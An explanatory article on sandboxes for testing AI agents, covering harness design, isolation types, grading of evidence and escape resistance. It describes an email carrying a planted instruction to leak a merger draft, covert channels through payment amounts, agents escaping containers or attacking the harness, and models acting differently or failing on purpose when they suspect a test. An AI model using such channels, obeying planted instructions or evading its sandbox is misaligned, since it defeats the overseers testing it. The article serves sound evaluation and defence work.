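# Sandboxes for testing AI agents: isolation, realism and what makes them adequate for safety research

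## What a sandbox for testing AI agents is

A sandbox for testing AI agents is a monitored environment that carries out an agent's actions and keeps their effects away from the outside world. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, a web browser or an email account, to complete a task over many steps. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers use sandboxes to learn what an agent can do, and how it tends to behave, before anyone gives it real accounts and machines. The word comes from computer security, where a sandbox restricts the permissions and resources of an untrusted program. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo note in *AI Sandboxes* (2026) that AI researchers also apply the word to simulators and supervised trials, which support quite different conclusions.

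### Why an agent needs an environment

Testing a chatbot takes little equipment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, describes the simplest kind of evaluation as a prompt, a response and some grading logic. A tester can ask a chatbot for something dangerous, mark the reply as a refusal or a lapse, and delete it before it can do any harm.

An AI agent takes actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file. Each action changes something, and the agent chooses its next action based on the result, so a small mistake early in a task can grow into a large one. A tester who wants to see the agent's tenth action therefore needs an environment that responds plausibly to the first nine. Older safety tests transfer poorly to agents for the same reason. *SafeClawBench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents that use tools, says that established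 chat-safety benchmarks do essential work but don't directly test an agent's lasting memory, the material its tools return to it, or changes in the state of the systems it works on.

A company might want to give an AI office assistant access to an employee's email, the shared files and a tool for paying suppliers, but first check whether the agent will leak a confidential document. To test this, testers invent a small firm with an inbox, a set of folders and a bank balance, and put a fictitious draft of merger terms among the files. They ask the agent to answer the mail and pay the invoices that are due. One email from an outside address contains a line telling the agent to forward the draft. Security researchers call this an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the agent reads while doing its job. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* (2026) lists messaging, search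 and payment tools among the other channels that can carry such instructions.

The testers could instead describe the situation to the model and ask what it would do. A good answer would show that the model knows the rule, but not whether it would still follow the rule thirty steps into a task, with an invoice half paid. Testing that requires having the model carry out a task of that length.

One run, meaning one attempt at the task from start to finish, would not be enough either, because agents behave differently from run to run. If the assistant protects the document with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, it protects the document in all of *k* runs with probability *p*^*k*. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75 per cent of the time, which has about a 42 per cent chance of succeeding three times in a row. At one run per working day, an assistant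 that is safe in 99 per cent of runs has only about a 37 per cent chance of going 100 days without a leak. Testers therefore need many runs from the same starting point. They can reset a simulated office to that point after each run, but not a real one.

### One tool call, step by step

Inspect is an open-source framework for evaluating AI models from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute has helped the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and two evaluation organisations, METR and Apollo Research, adopt its sandboxing software. Inspect's central design choice is to keep the model separate from the place where its commands run. Suppose the office assistant needs to see what a shared folder contains.

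1. Inspect sends the model the task, the history of the run so far and a description of each available tool. The model itself runs elsewhere, often on its developer's servers.
2. The model produces a piece of text that names a tool, here one for listing files, and the folder to list. At this point nothing has happened to any file. The model has only written a request.
3. Inspect reads the request and starts the tool's code in its own process, outside the sandbox.
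4. The tool's code passes the actual command through a function called `sandbox()` into a container, a walled-off set of processes on the host machine. The command runs there and finds the files that the testers copied in.
5. The list of files travels back through the tool to Inspect, which adds it to the history and sends the longer history to the model for the next step.

Inspect reports only some errors to the model. If the folder does not exist, the model receives the error message and can try something else. If Inspect loses its connection to a remote container, the run ends with an error that is not passed to the model, which helps prevent an equipment fault from being mistaken for a failure by the agent. When a command produces more than 10 megabytes of output, the built-in sandboxes discard the beginning without raising an error, so an agent can receive partial output that looks complete.

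UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, part of Inspect's technical documentation, warns that setting up a sandbox does not move the tools into it. Only the work that a tool hands over through `sandbox()` happens inside. Inspect's web-search tool runs outside, so the container's network settings don't affect it. UK AISI's *Standard Tools* describes another tool that runs the model's Python code on the model provider's infrastructure. An agent described as "in a sandbox" may therefore still take actions outside it. For example, if the office assistant's payment tool contacts a real bank from Inspect's own process, isolating the container does not stop the payment.

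The design gives testers a good deal of control because Inspect starts every command inside the container. But the output has to return to Inspect, and UK AISI acknowledges that a sandboxed agent might one day use that return path to attack Inspect's own code.

### The parts of a sandbox

The office test contains all the parts that a sandbox for agents normally has.

| Part | What it does | In the office test |
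|---|---|---|
| Agent | Chooses and requests actions | The language model at work as an assistant |
| Harness | Gives the model its instructions and tools, and passes its actions on | Inspect and the code of the email, file and payment tools |
| Simulated world | Responds to the actions | The invented firm's inbox, folders, suppliers and bank balance |
| Boundary | Keeps effects inside | The container, the blocked network and the limits on what each tool may do |
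| Monitor | Watches a run in progress and may stop it | A program or person that looks out for attempts to reach real systems |
| Record | Preserves what happened | The transcript, the sent mail, the payment ledger and the final state of the files |
| Grader | Decides how the run went | A check on whether the merger draft reached an outsider |

Usage of the term "harness" varies a little. Anthropic distinguishes an agent harness, which lets the model act, from an evaluation harness, which runs and scores the tests. It stresses that any result depends on both the model and its harness. For example, the same model may leak more or less information with different email tools. The simulated world can also be very simple. *LPS-Bench* (2026), a test of how safely agents plan long tasks, uses mock tools that imitate a file system or a web page and return predictable results with no live system behind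 them.

The grader needs the most thought, because an agent's own account of its work is poor evidence. Anthropic gives the example of a booking agent that reports a flight as booked when the database holds no reservation. The office assistant could also say that it shared nothing confidential while the draft sits in the sent mail. *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale* goes further and leaves the model's reasoning out of its formal description of behaviour, on the grounds that executed actions and their effects determine whether an outcome was safe.

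Checking the final state is still not enough, because a harmless ending can follow a dangerous sequence of steps. *LPS-Bench* therefore grades the whole run. If the assistant made the merger folder public, noticed the mistake two minutes later and closed it, a grader that compared the files before and after would find nothing wrong. The model's reasoning is also useful, at least for diagnosis. An assistant that confused two addresses and one that obeyed the planted instruction may leave identical sent folders, but the developer would need to fix different things.

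### Benchmarks, simulators, cyber ranges and regulatory sandboxes

Several terms overlap with "sandbox", and Singh and colleagues distinguish them by the boundary each one sets and the evidence it yields. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed procedure and scoring method, made for comparison. The office test would become part of a benchmark if the testers wrote fifty such mornings, settled the scoring and ran every new model through them. The benchmark would run inside the sandbox.

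A simulator is an artificial world that responds to actions. It does not have to be contained, so the invented firm would still be a simulator if it ran on a machine with an open internet connection. A cyber range, by contrast, is a closed network in which people or programs practise attack and defence while observers record the traffic. Many security tests for AI agents take place in something very like a cyber range, and in those cases the terms "sandbox" and "cyber range" overlap.

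A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement. Under the EU AI Act, for instance, a company can develop and test a system for a limited time under the supervision of a public authority. The company in the example might join such a scheme and try its assistant on real employees with real mail. It would receive approvals, guidance and reports, but Singh and colleagues caution that taking part does not amount to technical validation. Their own term "AI sandbox", which they define formally, also covers supervised real-world trials. People who test language-model agents generally use "sandbox" more narrowly, to mean a closed software environment of the kind that Inspect provides.

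### From the confinement problem to AI

The idea of confining a program predates AI agents. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) asks how a customer who runs someone else's program on private data can be sure that it will not pass the data to the program's owner. It assumes that the computer already stops the program from reading anything else. Lampson listed the routes he could think of. The program might write to a file that its owner can read later, or send a message. It might also alternate between heavy and light use of the machine, so that another program could read the pattern as a code. He called routes of this last kind covert channels because they were not meant to carry information.

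One channel on Lampson's list is the bill that the program's owner must receive, in which the program can encode data. The office assistant could do the same with a payment tool. If it can freely choose the pence in a payment, that choice has 100 possible values and carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, which is more than enough for a letter of the alphabet. A grader that searches the sent mail for passages of the merger draft would miss this. Lampson's remedy was to let the customer determine what goes into such channels. In the office test, the harness could refuse any payment that does not match an invoice. Where full control is impractical, he suggested limiting how much can leak.

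Forbidding a confined program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but he judged this rule quite impractical. He also did not promise that a program that works when unconfined will still work under confinement.

Two years later Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined confinement as giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release them. They also set out eight design principles for protection, several of which apply directly to sandboxes. Least privilege means that a program gets only the permissions its job requires, so an assistant that pays invoices should not be able to add new payees. Complete mediation means that the system checks every access. Fail-safe defaults mean that a program has no access until somebody grants it.

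Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, shows how easily a setup can violate that last principle. If a tester supplies no network configuration, Inspect generates one that blocks network access. A custom configuration replaces the generated one completely, and Docker Compose, the underlying container software, then allows outbound internet access unless the tester blocks it. Saltzer and Schroeder also warned more generally that security is a negative requirement, so proving that a system meets it would require showing that the designers had anticipated every possible threat.

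Writers on advanced AI discussed this problem well before there were agents to test. In 2012 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy borrowed Lampson's term for the task of containing a system more intelligent than its keepers. Proposals from this period, often called "AI boxing", tended to restrict the system to a narrow channel, such as typed answers to questions, and much of the debate was about whether it could persuade its keepers to release it. The problem is different for present-day agents, because testers have to give them tools and let them use those tools. UK AISI found that some existing sandboxes could run Python code securely but gave the agent no access to the internet or the file system. The institute adds that it is hard to predict which tools a model will need, how well it will use them and whether it will pursue goals of its own.

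### Containing and informing

A sandbox must contain the agent and show testers how the agent would behave outside it. In the office test, these two requirements conflict almost immediately.

Suppose the testers cautiously block all mail to outside addresses. They see no leaks in a hundred runs, but they learn very little from this because the assistant had no way to email the document to anyone outside. If they instead connect a real email account and a real bank, a leak would be strong evidence, but any mistake would also be real. Leaking the merger draft would hurt nobody, because it is invented. The boundary is there because the assistant might also write to strangers or spend the company's money.

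The usual compromise is to simulate the outside services an agent uses. For example, a fake mail server accepts the agent's message, reports it as delivered and keeps it for the grader. This works well until the agent needs something the testers haven't simulated. If a supplier never answers, or a link in an invoice leads nowhere, the agent may stop work for a reason that would not arise in a real office. The testers can spend time improving the simulation, or they can connect the sandbox to the real internet so that the link works, but that also gives the agent a way out of the sandbox.

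The monitor raises the same difficulty if it stops every run in which the assistant opens the merger draft. That would prevent some leaks, but it would also end the runs in which the assistant would have read "confidential" at the top of the page and closed the file.

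## What makes a sandbox adequate

Such a monitor spoils a test of whether the assistant would leak the merger draft, but not a test of whether it can find the draft among several hundred files, because the run already contains that answer when the monitor ends it. The same sandbox is therefore adequate for a claim about finding documents but not for one about leaking them.

The standard also depends on the decision that the claim will inform. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a trial safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It concerns a coding agent at a company called RobotCorp, which must decide whether to fund more work. The case therefore argues only that deployment could be justified later, once the planned controls exist and the evidence meets its objectives.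 Alongside its claims, the case lists warrants, which state what a step in the argument depends on, and defeaters, which could undo a claim. Test results that are sufficient for a funding decision might fall far short of what the company would need before giving the agent access to its product code.

### Writing down the claim

Singh and colleagues offer a way of stating exactly what a sandbox test supports. They model a sandbox as a tuple, a fixed list of parts:

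*S* = (*U*, *E*, *B*, *C*, *M*, *I*, *A*, *R*)

In the office test, the letters stand for the following:

- *U*, the system under test, is the assistant, meaning the language model together with its harness.
- *E*, the environment, is the invented firm with its inbox, folders, suppliers and bank balance.
- *B*, the boundary, includes the container and the blocked network, and also the rules on who may see the data.
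- *C*, the controllable variables, are the things testers can set, such as the day's emails and the wording of the planted instruction.
- *M*, monitoring and measurement, covers the logging of each action and the check on whether the draft reached an outsider.
- *I*, the interventions, are the ways to step in, such as a reset or a blocked payment.
- *A*, the evidence artifacts, are what remains afterwards: transcripts, software versions, settings and the final state of the files.
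- *R*, the residual risk, is whatever can still go wrong with all the controls in place.

*C* determines how far a result generalizes. If the planted instruction has the same wording every morning, the test covers only that wording. *R* includes misreadings of the result as well as escapes. This is sensible because a company that overrates its test may connect an unsafe assistant to real accounts even though nothing escaped the sandbox.

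A properly stated sandbox result specifies the system tested, the property it showed, the sandbox and its assumptions, the interventions and measurements used, the scenarios covered, and the uncertainty. For example, a report might say that an office assistant forwarded the merger draft on none of 300 simulated mornings scripted by the testers, in a simulated office that was reset after each run and where all sent mail was checked. Such a result supports a claim about the system's behavior in deployment but does not prove it.

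The leak rate is more uncertain than a test with no leaks suggests. If *n* independent runs produce no leak, the 95 per cent upper limit on the rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*. For 300 runs, that is about 1 per cent. At that rate, an assistant that faced one such situation each working day would more likely than not leak something within 100 working days. The limit also applies only to situations like those the testers simulated.

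The listed assumptions concern fidelity (which features of real use the sandbox reproduces), coverage (which scenarios and attacks it includes), observability (what the testers can see), containment (which harms they have prevented), transfer (why the result should hold elsewhere) and governance (who can audit it). Singh and colleagues argue that a result misleads when testers leave an assumption unstated and readers supply the most favourable one. For example, if every planted instruction in the office test came from an unknown outside address, a manager who reads only "no leaks in 300 runs" may assume that the test also covered messages from a colleague's hijacked account.

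### Grading the evidence

Singh and colleagues grade sandboxes on fifteen dimensions. They wrote the framework largely for robots, vehicles and industrial plants, so some dimensions, such as the realism of motors and valves, don't apply to an office assistant. Others apply directly to software agents, whose testers need to vary the scenarios (controllability), capture the events that would explain a failure (observability), limit the harm (containment) and rerun the experiment from saved versions and settings (reproducibility). Testers also need credible attacks, enough runs to support their claims, and some comparison between results inside and outside the sandbox. Fidelity has to be adapted, because the paper's revised version defines it through camera images, weather and traffic. For an office assistant, the equivalents would be the mail, the suppliers' replies and the errors that tools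 return.

Testers can easily mistake a sandbox's strength on one dimension for strength on another. For example, if they save every version and setting, they can repeat the office test exactly, but repeating it would not show whether real suppliers write like the invented ones.

Each capability is graded Absent, Weak, Moderate or Strong. Strong requires documented measurements that a reviewer can inspect. Moderate means the documentation makes the capability plausible but its validation is incomplete. Weak means the capability is partial, relies on a stand-in or depends on undocumented defaults. A fifth label, Unclear, marks insufficient public evidence and is treated as Absent when deciding what the evidence supports. The grades are not numeric because numbers would imply more precision than the evidence usually has.

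The rule for combining the grades is to take the lowest. Let Rel(*D*) be the set of dimensions whose failure would, on its own, invalidate the argument for claim *D*, and let *e*(*d*) be the grade on dimension *d*. The evidence then supports the claim at most at the level

*L*(*D*) = min *e*(*d*), taken over all *d* in Rel(*D*).

Suppose the company wants to claim that the assistant will not obey instructions planted in its incoming mail, and the testers consider five dimensions necessary.

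| Dimension | State of the office test | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Complete transcripts and sent mail, which an outside reviewer has checked | Strong |
| Reproducibility | Saved versions and settings, from which the reviewer reran the test | Strong |
| Fidelity | An inbox modelled on the company's own, without a measured comparison | Moderate |
| Transfer evidence | One small comparison with archived real mail | Moderate |
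| Attack injection | A single planted sentence, identical in every run | Weak |

The rule caps the claim at Weak. Averaging the grades, with Absent as 0 and Strong as 3, gives (3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 1)/5 = 2.2, slightly better than Moderate. If the testers spend a month improving the inbox and the comparison with real mail until both reach Strong, the average rises to 2.6, but the cap stays at Weak because the assistant has still faced only one planted sentence. If they had instead written enough varied attacks to reach Moderate, the average would have risen only to 2.4, but the cap would have risen to Moderate.

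The average also depends on an arbitrary choice of numbers. Suppose one sandbox has one Strong grade and one Weak, and another has two Moderates. On a scale from 0 to 3, both average 2. Counting Strong as 4 gives the first sandbox a higher average, while counting Moderate as 2.5 instead gives the second a higher one. The minimum depends only on the order of the grades, so it always ranks the second sandbox higher.

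Singh and colleagues apply the rule to an agent tested in WebArena, a set of self-hosted web applications, and ToolSandbox, which supplies mock tools that track earlier actions. The agent's high task success supports the claim that it completes the tasks with the authority it has inside the sandbox, but not the inference that it can safely use a person's real accounts. The sandbox is Strong on observability and reproducibility, Weak on attacks because the tasks rarely include planted instructions, and Weak on the transfer of consequences because mock tools lack the irreversible effects of real ones. Evidence about containing an agent with authority over real accounts is Absent, so support for the inference is Absent too.

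More realism would not always raise the cap. Another of their cases is a program that detects attacks on SWaT, a water-treatment testbed with real controllers, sensors and actuators. In an early version of the paper, it is graded Strong on six dimensions, but the claim that the detector would protect a different plant is graded no higher than Weak, because the evidence comes from one set of attacks at one plant.

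### Objections to the weakest-link rule

The grades are judgements that the authors made without an independent panel, and in the agent case they changed between versions of the paper. The early version grades containment Weak and a separate entry for real-account consequences Absent, while the revised version grades containment itself Absent. The cap stays the same only because both versions include an Absent grade. Using the minimum makes the verdict especially sensitive to errors in grading, since one harsh grade lowers it however good the rest are. But the minimum also shows which grade to dispute, which an average would hide. Anyone who rejects the verdict on the office assistant has to argue that one repeated sentence is a fair sample of attacks.

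Choosing which dimensions are necessary leaves more room for discretion. A developer could move the office assistant from Weak to Moderate by leaving out attack injection. Singh and colleagues rule out dropping a dimension merely because its grade is inconvenient, and where possible they base the choice on existing standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles. In the early version they find no applicable standard for tool-using agents, so they use a threat model instead, which is an account of who or what might cause harm and how. They concede that this makes the verdict easier to contest. The problem is serious, because a company that writes its own threat model has a good deal of control over its own grade.

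Offsetting a weakness with a safeguard changes the claim being made, which is the best reply to the further objection that strong evidence on one dimension can make up for weakness on another. For example, the company could install a filter that blocks outgoing messages containing text from a confidential file, and then worry less about how the assistant responds to planted instructions. The company would then be claiming only that the assistant and the filter together let nothing confidential out, so it would need evidence about the filter instead of evidence that the assistant resists planted instructions. Singh and colleagues add that this works only if the safeguard does not share the weakness, as an emergency stop would if it relied on the same sensors as the robot it guards. A filter that used the same language model to judge whether a message looked confidential would share the assistant's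 weakness, because one planted instruction could fool both.

The reply doesn't cover every case. Two independent filters might each miss 10 per cent of leaks but together miss only 1 per cent, and the lower of their two grades doesn't reflect that gain. The rule is designed for claims that need all of their supports, and interactions between supports are left to the written argument.

The rule can also be too generous. Suppose a claim requires five things to be true and each is 90 per cent likely. The minimum is 90 per cent, but the probability that all five hold is only 59 per cent if they are independent, and can be as low as 50 per cent if no two failures coincide. The early version of the paper called the minimum a conservative lower bound. It is actually a ceiling, and the revised version correctly states that it is neither a probability of safety nor a lower bound on reliability. The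 revised version also keeps the full list of grades, as earlier work on the credibility of simulations did, and uses the minimum only to limit what a reader may infer, which is its most defensible use.

### From the sandbox to real use

None of the fifteen dimensions specifically covers whether an agent recognises that it is being tested, although the paper's threat model includes a system that hides unsafe behaviour. The validity of the score has no dimension of its own either, and the paper lists it under general threats to validity. For an AI agent, either problem alone can invalidate a result. Concluding that an agent will behave safely in use because it behaved safely in the sandbox therefore requires five premises.

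1. The boundary held. The agent had only the tools, information and contacts that the testers gave it. If it reached the internet, it may have harmed someone, and it was also no longer taking the test that they had designed.
2. The record is complete and true. If the assistant leaks the draft through a channel that nobody logs, the run looks exactly like one without a leak.
3. The conditions resemble real use. The tasks, tools, permissions and pressures are close enough to those of the real office for the behaviour to carry over.
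4. The agent did not act differently because it took the run for a test. An assistant that guards the draft because it suspects a check may be less careful with a real one. Researchers call a model's recognition of a test evaluation awareness.
5. The score measures what it claims to. A grader that searches the sent mail for exact sentences from the draft will pass an assistant that paraphrased them.

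If one of these premises is false, the assistant may still be safe, but the test is no longer good evidence that it is. A safety case would list each premise as a warrant, alongside its possible defeaters. For example, discovering that one tool kept no log would defeat the claim that the record is complete.

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that ask a language model how it would behave and then draw conclusions about agents built on that model. Such tests assume that the answers carry over to a model working through a scaffold, roughly what is here called a harness, and that behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. A sandbox test needs the first assumption only if the company deploys the assistant in a different harness from the one it tested, but it always needs the second. The paper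 treats evaluation awareness as part of the second assumption. Separating awareness from realism is still worthwhile, because a weak model may fail to recognise a crude simulation, while a capable model may recognise a very good one.

### Capabilities, propensities and safeguards

Some claims need fewer premises. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young define a capability, roughly, as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, and a propensity as a tendency in its behaviour. The office assistant is capable of forwarding any file, but the company hopes it has no propensity to forward confidential ones.

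A successful run is strong evidence of a capability. If the assistant reconciles a difficult set of accounts, the testers need to know that it had no outside help, that the record of the run is accurate and that the grader was right to count it as a success. It hardly matters whether the assistant suspected a test, because suspecting one would not make it better at reconciling accounts. The sandbox needs to be realistic only to the extent that the testers' claim extends beyond the accounts in the test.

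A failed run is harder to interpret than a successful one. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (displaying it successfully). A model may fail at something it can do because a tool was broken or because it held back on purpose. Anyone who claims that a model cannot do something must therefore rule out deliberate failure and try hard to draw out its best work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concluded that current tests were not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour.

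Propensity claims need all five premises, and depend most on the sandbox being realistic and the agent not reacting to the test. *PropensityBench* (2025) gives agents proxy tools that simulate dangerous capabilities. A model can choose to use such a tool even if it could not carry out the dangerous act, so the benchmark separates choice from ability. It has eight environments and five agent roles for each domain of risk, and an agent that does not complete its task receives further messages that put it under pressure. Because the tools are imitations, the results depend heavily on whether a model treats them as it would treat real ones.

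Propensity is also harder to establish when testers don't know what the agent will encounter. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this varies with the other agents involved. If the office assistant deals only with agents that the company runs, testers can simulate them with full knowledge of their design. If suppliers use their own agents to answer mail, testers must guess at their behaviour or arrange joint exercises. In an open environment, the possible counterparties are unlimited and keep changing, so old results become outdated. The less a company knows about what the assistant will encounter, the more it has to rely on evidence of what the assistant can do. It would then have reason to restrict the assistant's permissions even if every propensity test went well.

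The realism of a test of safeguards against misuse depends largely on the attackers, who should be as skilled and persistent as the ones the developer expects. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) considers an AI assistant whose developer cannot argue that it is too weak to cause serious harm. The developer instead describes who might misuse it and how, tests the safeguards against that scenario, and argues that the remaining risk is below a set threshold.

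How much evaluation awareness matters depends on the safeguard. A simple mail filter works the same way whether or not the agent suspects a test, and testers can try it on scripted leaks without using an agent. If the safeguard is the model's own refusal, suspicion may make it look stronger than it is. The safeguard being tested is also separate from the sandbox around the whole test, so an agent getting past the mail filter that the company plans to deploy is a finding, while an agent getting past the sandbox is an accident.

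### Separate sandboxes for behaviour and security

Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, recommend maintaining two sandboxes. A behaviour sandbox measures whether the agent attempts unsafe actions, while a security sandbox measures whether someone can induce it to bypass its policy wrappers, the code around the tools that enforces rules on their use. This is practical advice from a survey, which didn't test two sandboxes against one, but the office test makes the reason for it easy to see.

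Suppose no confidential mail gets out in 300 runs with the outgoing filter switched on. The assistant may never have tried to send any, or it may have tried forty times and been blocked by the filter each time. In a behaviour sandbox, the testers could switch the filter off and have a fake mail server accept everything, so that the assistant can complete every attempt. In a security sandbox, they would install the filter as the company plans to use it and have a determined attacker try to defeat the whole setup.

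Sandboxed testing is the third of seven stages that Qi and colleagues propose, after replays of known failures and simulations of rare events. A later stage, which they call shadow mode, gives the agent real inputs but stops it from affecting the outside world. Shadow mode can provide evidence of how closely a test resembles real use, which a sandbox set in an invented office cannot.

They also advise against averaging stress tests with ordinary runs. If the assistant leaks on none of 990 ordinary mornings and on 5 of 10 mornings with an attack, the combined leak rate is only 0.5 per cent, even though the rate under attack is 50 per cent. They mention a rule of thumb for safety-critical uses, which is a limit of 0.1 per cent on catastrophic events in high-risk scenarios. A team would need about 3,000 independent runs without such an event to support that figure with 95 per cent confidence.

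Multiplying the results of the two sandboxes gives a valid leak rate only if the attempts used to test the filter resemble the ones the assistant makes in use. For example, if the assistant attempts a leak in 2 per cent of runs and the filter misses 5 per cent of attempts, the estimate is one leak in 1,000 runs. But an assistant under a clever attacker's influence may attempt leaks more often and also disguise them better. Both rates would then rise, and the estimate would be too low.

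## Isolation and resistance to escape

That estimate also assumes that every leak passes through the filter. If the assistant can break out of its container, or use a tool that sends data from another machine, the filter's 5 per cent miss rate is irrelevant. The first of the five premises, that the boundary held, must therefore be true of the agent's tools, the machine it runs on and every network connection it can use.

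### Tooling, host and network

The sandboxing protocol that UK AISI published alongside its toolkit in August 2025 classifies isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation restricts which tools a model can use and whether it can execute code at all. Host isolation prevents the model from escaping to the host machine or damaging it. Network isolation controls which outside systems the model can reach, including the internet. A code such as T0.H2.N2 gives the isolation level on each axis. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) uses T0.H2.N2 for an operator who runs untrusted code, such as Python written by an agent, on infrastructure they control and trust.

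Tests differ in how much they can restrict each axis. The office assistant needs only mail, file and payment tools, so its testers can withhold the command line, which makes an attack on the host much harder. A coding agent has to run the code it writes, so its testers must rely on host and network isolation. A test of how an agent responds to malicious web pages may need the real web, in which case the testers should be careful about what data and credentials they put in the sandbox.

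At UK AISI, the senior person responsible for an evaluation and its technical lead decide the level of isolation case by case. More capable models and higher stakes call for stronger isolation. The toolkit offers Docker containers for getting started, Kubernetes clusters for environments with many containers, and full virtual machines for high-risk tests. In 2025 the institute was mainly concerned that agents would damage infrastructure by accident. It was also running more tests of whether an agent can escape, and researching defences against models that might attack their sandboxes unprompted. A container with a memory limit and no access to the host's files may be enough to contain an accident, but a test that tells an agent to break out needs a boundary designed to withstand a deliberate attack.

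Choosing isolation by risk has a weakness, because evaluators often run a test to find out how capable a model is. If they match the isolation to the capability they expect, it will be too weak when the model is more capable than that.

METR's *Isolation Levels*, part of the documentation for its evaluation platform Hawk, takes a simpler approach with two levels. METR recommends the stricter one for any test that can run under it. At that level, containers run without special privileges, the person who launches the test decides which network access to allow, and a further barrier separates the agent from the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. If Hawk cannot apply one of these controls, it stops the run with an error instead of starting a weaker sandbox. The weaker level, usually an ordinary container, is the default unless the platform's operator changes it.

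Some tests cannot run at the strict level because none of METR's hardened options can use a graphics processor (GPU), which many machine-learning tasks need. Testers can request an exception, but the part of the sandbox that uses the GPU then runs as an ordinary container. METR suggests compensating for the weaker isolation with no internet access, closer monitoring, human approval of actions or dedicated machines. In the terms of UK AISI's protocol, removing internet access accepts a lower level on the host axis in return for a higher one on the network axis.

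### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

shayon.dev's *Let's discuss sandbox isolation* (2026), an engineer's essay, points out that people call containers and virtual machines "isolated" even though they have very different boundaries and fail in different ways. Much of the difference comes down to the kernel. Programs ask the kernel for files, memory and devices through system calls, and a program that takes over the kernel controls everything running on it.

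| Kind of isolation | What it shares with the host | Main costs | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | The kernel, and everything the rules do not block | Rules written for each program | Limiting trusted programs; an extra layer inside something stronger |
| Container | The kernel | Few; fast to start, and can use GPUs | Low-risk tests where accidents are the main worry |
| Container with a user-space kernel | The host's kernel, but only through a substitute kernel | Some programs behave differently; system calls are slower | Untrusted code, especially in large numbers of runs |
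| Lightweight virtual machine | The hypervisor and the hardware | Memory and processors often fixed in advance; few simulated devices | Agents that might attack the kernel |
| Full virtual machine | The hypervisor and the hardware | Most memory and slowest to start | High-risk tests; tasks that need a complete computer or another operating system |

A process restriction is a rule that the kernel enforces on one program, such as a list of the folders it may open or the system calls it may make. A container adds a separate view of files, processes and networks, but it still uses the host's kernel. When Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked the kernel version inside a container, it was identical to the host's. An agent inside the container may therefore be able to exploit any known kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger on the host.

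A user-space kernel is a substitute kernel that runs as an ordinary program. The best-known example is gVisor. *gVisor Isolation*, from the Kubernetes project Agent Sandbox, describes how it intercepts a program's system calls and handles them itself. An attack written for the Linux kernel therefore runs against different code. A lightweight virtual machine, or microVM, has a real kernel of its own, so an agent that takes over that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. Docker's *Isolation layers* describes a product that gives every coding agent its own microVM. A full virtual machine simulates more of a computer's devices and can run almost any operating system. It also exposes more hypervisor code to attack, so it is not automatically safer than a microVM.

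Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran the same small workloads in five products and counted the distinct system calls each made to the host. The container made about 60, gVisor between 33 and 41, and the three microVM products between 5 and 25. They conclude that the classes separate cleanly, but the classes overlap on another of their measures. Of 14 kernel features associated with past attacks, an agent could reach 5 in gVisor, 11 in the container, and 7, 11 and 12 in the three microVMs. A microVM is still stronger than a container, because the features an agent reaches in it usually belong to the microVM's own kernel rather than the host's. But the label "microVM" is not enough to determine how well a particular product protects its host.

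*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) advises agent developers to treat plain Docker isolation as insufficient by default. It cites the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends a hypervisor as a minimum, with containers inside it to remove unnecessary privileges.

Stronger isolation can also change the test. METR reports that web browsers' built-in sandboxes fail in one of its microVM types. In one network configuration, every port on an outside machine looks open to a port scan, the usual way to find which services a machine offers. An agent in a security test might waste hours on services that don't exist, and its low score would partly reflect the sandbox. METR also measured a microVM setup that started about 35 programs a second. A variant that did not wait for each start to be recorded managed about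 410, so much of the first setup's slowness came from monitoring.

Testers can measure such effects before changing the isolation. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports more than 74,000 side-by-side comparisons between gVisor and ordinary containers, along with fixes for problems that real workloads exposed. An evaluator who tests two models under different kinds of isolation needs a smaller version of the same comparison to check whether a difference in scores comes from the sandbox.

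Any of these boundaries weakens if nobody updates it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that when researchers disclosed a flaw in coordination with the developers of isolation software, a fix was typically ready the same day. Products built on that software took from zero to more than 471 days to adopt newer versions. UK AISI explains that Inspect checks whether Docker has the features it needs, but not whether anyone has installed Docker's security updates. Locking software to exact versions makes a test easier to repeat, but it also preserves old flaws until someone changes the versions.

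A lack of published vulnerabilities can also be misleading. One of the five products relied on isolation software with none, but that software also had no public programme of fuzzing (automated testing with malformed inputs) and no academic study. Andronchik and Lokhmakov left it unranked for vulnerability history because it had received too little scrutiny to judge.

### Denial by default and least privilege

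Denial by default is another name for Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. METR's *Sandbox Network Isolation* describes a sandbox that, with no network settings, can reach only its own containers and the cluster's internal DNS. If a coding agent needs to install Python packages, the tester lists the exact names of the package sites, and a proxy outside the sandbox forwards requests only to those sites. By default, the proxy accepts only the kinds of request normally used for reading. An agent can copy a public code repository from GitHub but cannot upload to it.

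At the strict level, the task's author cannot add to the tester's list. If the author requests internet access for a task and the tester has allowed none, Hawk stops the task before the first run. METR also rejects any sandbox setting that its staff have not reviewed, including those added by a software update. A list of forbidden settings would instead let a new one through until somebody noticed it.

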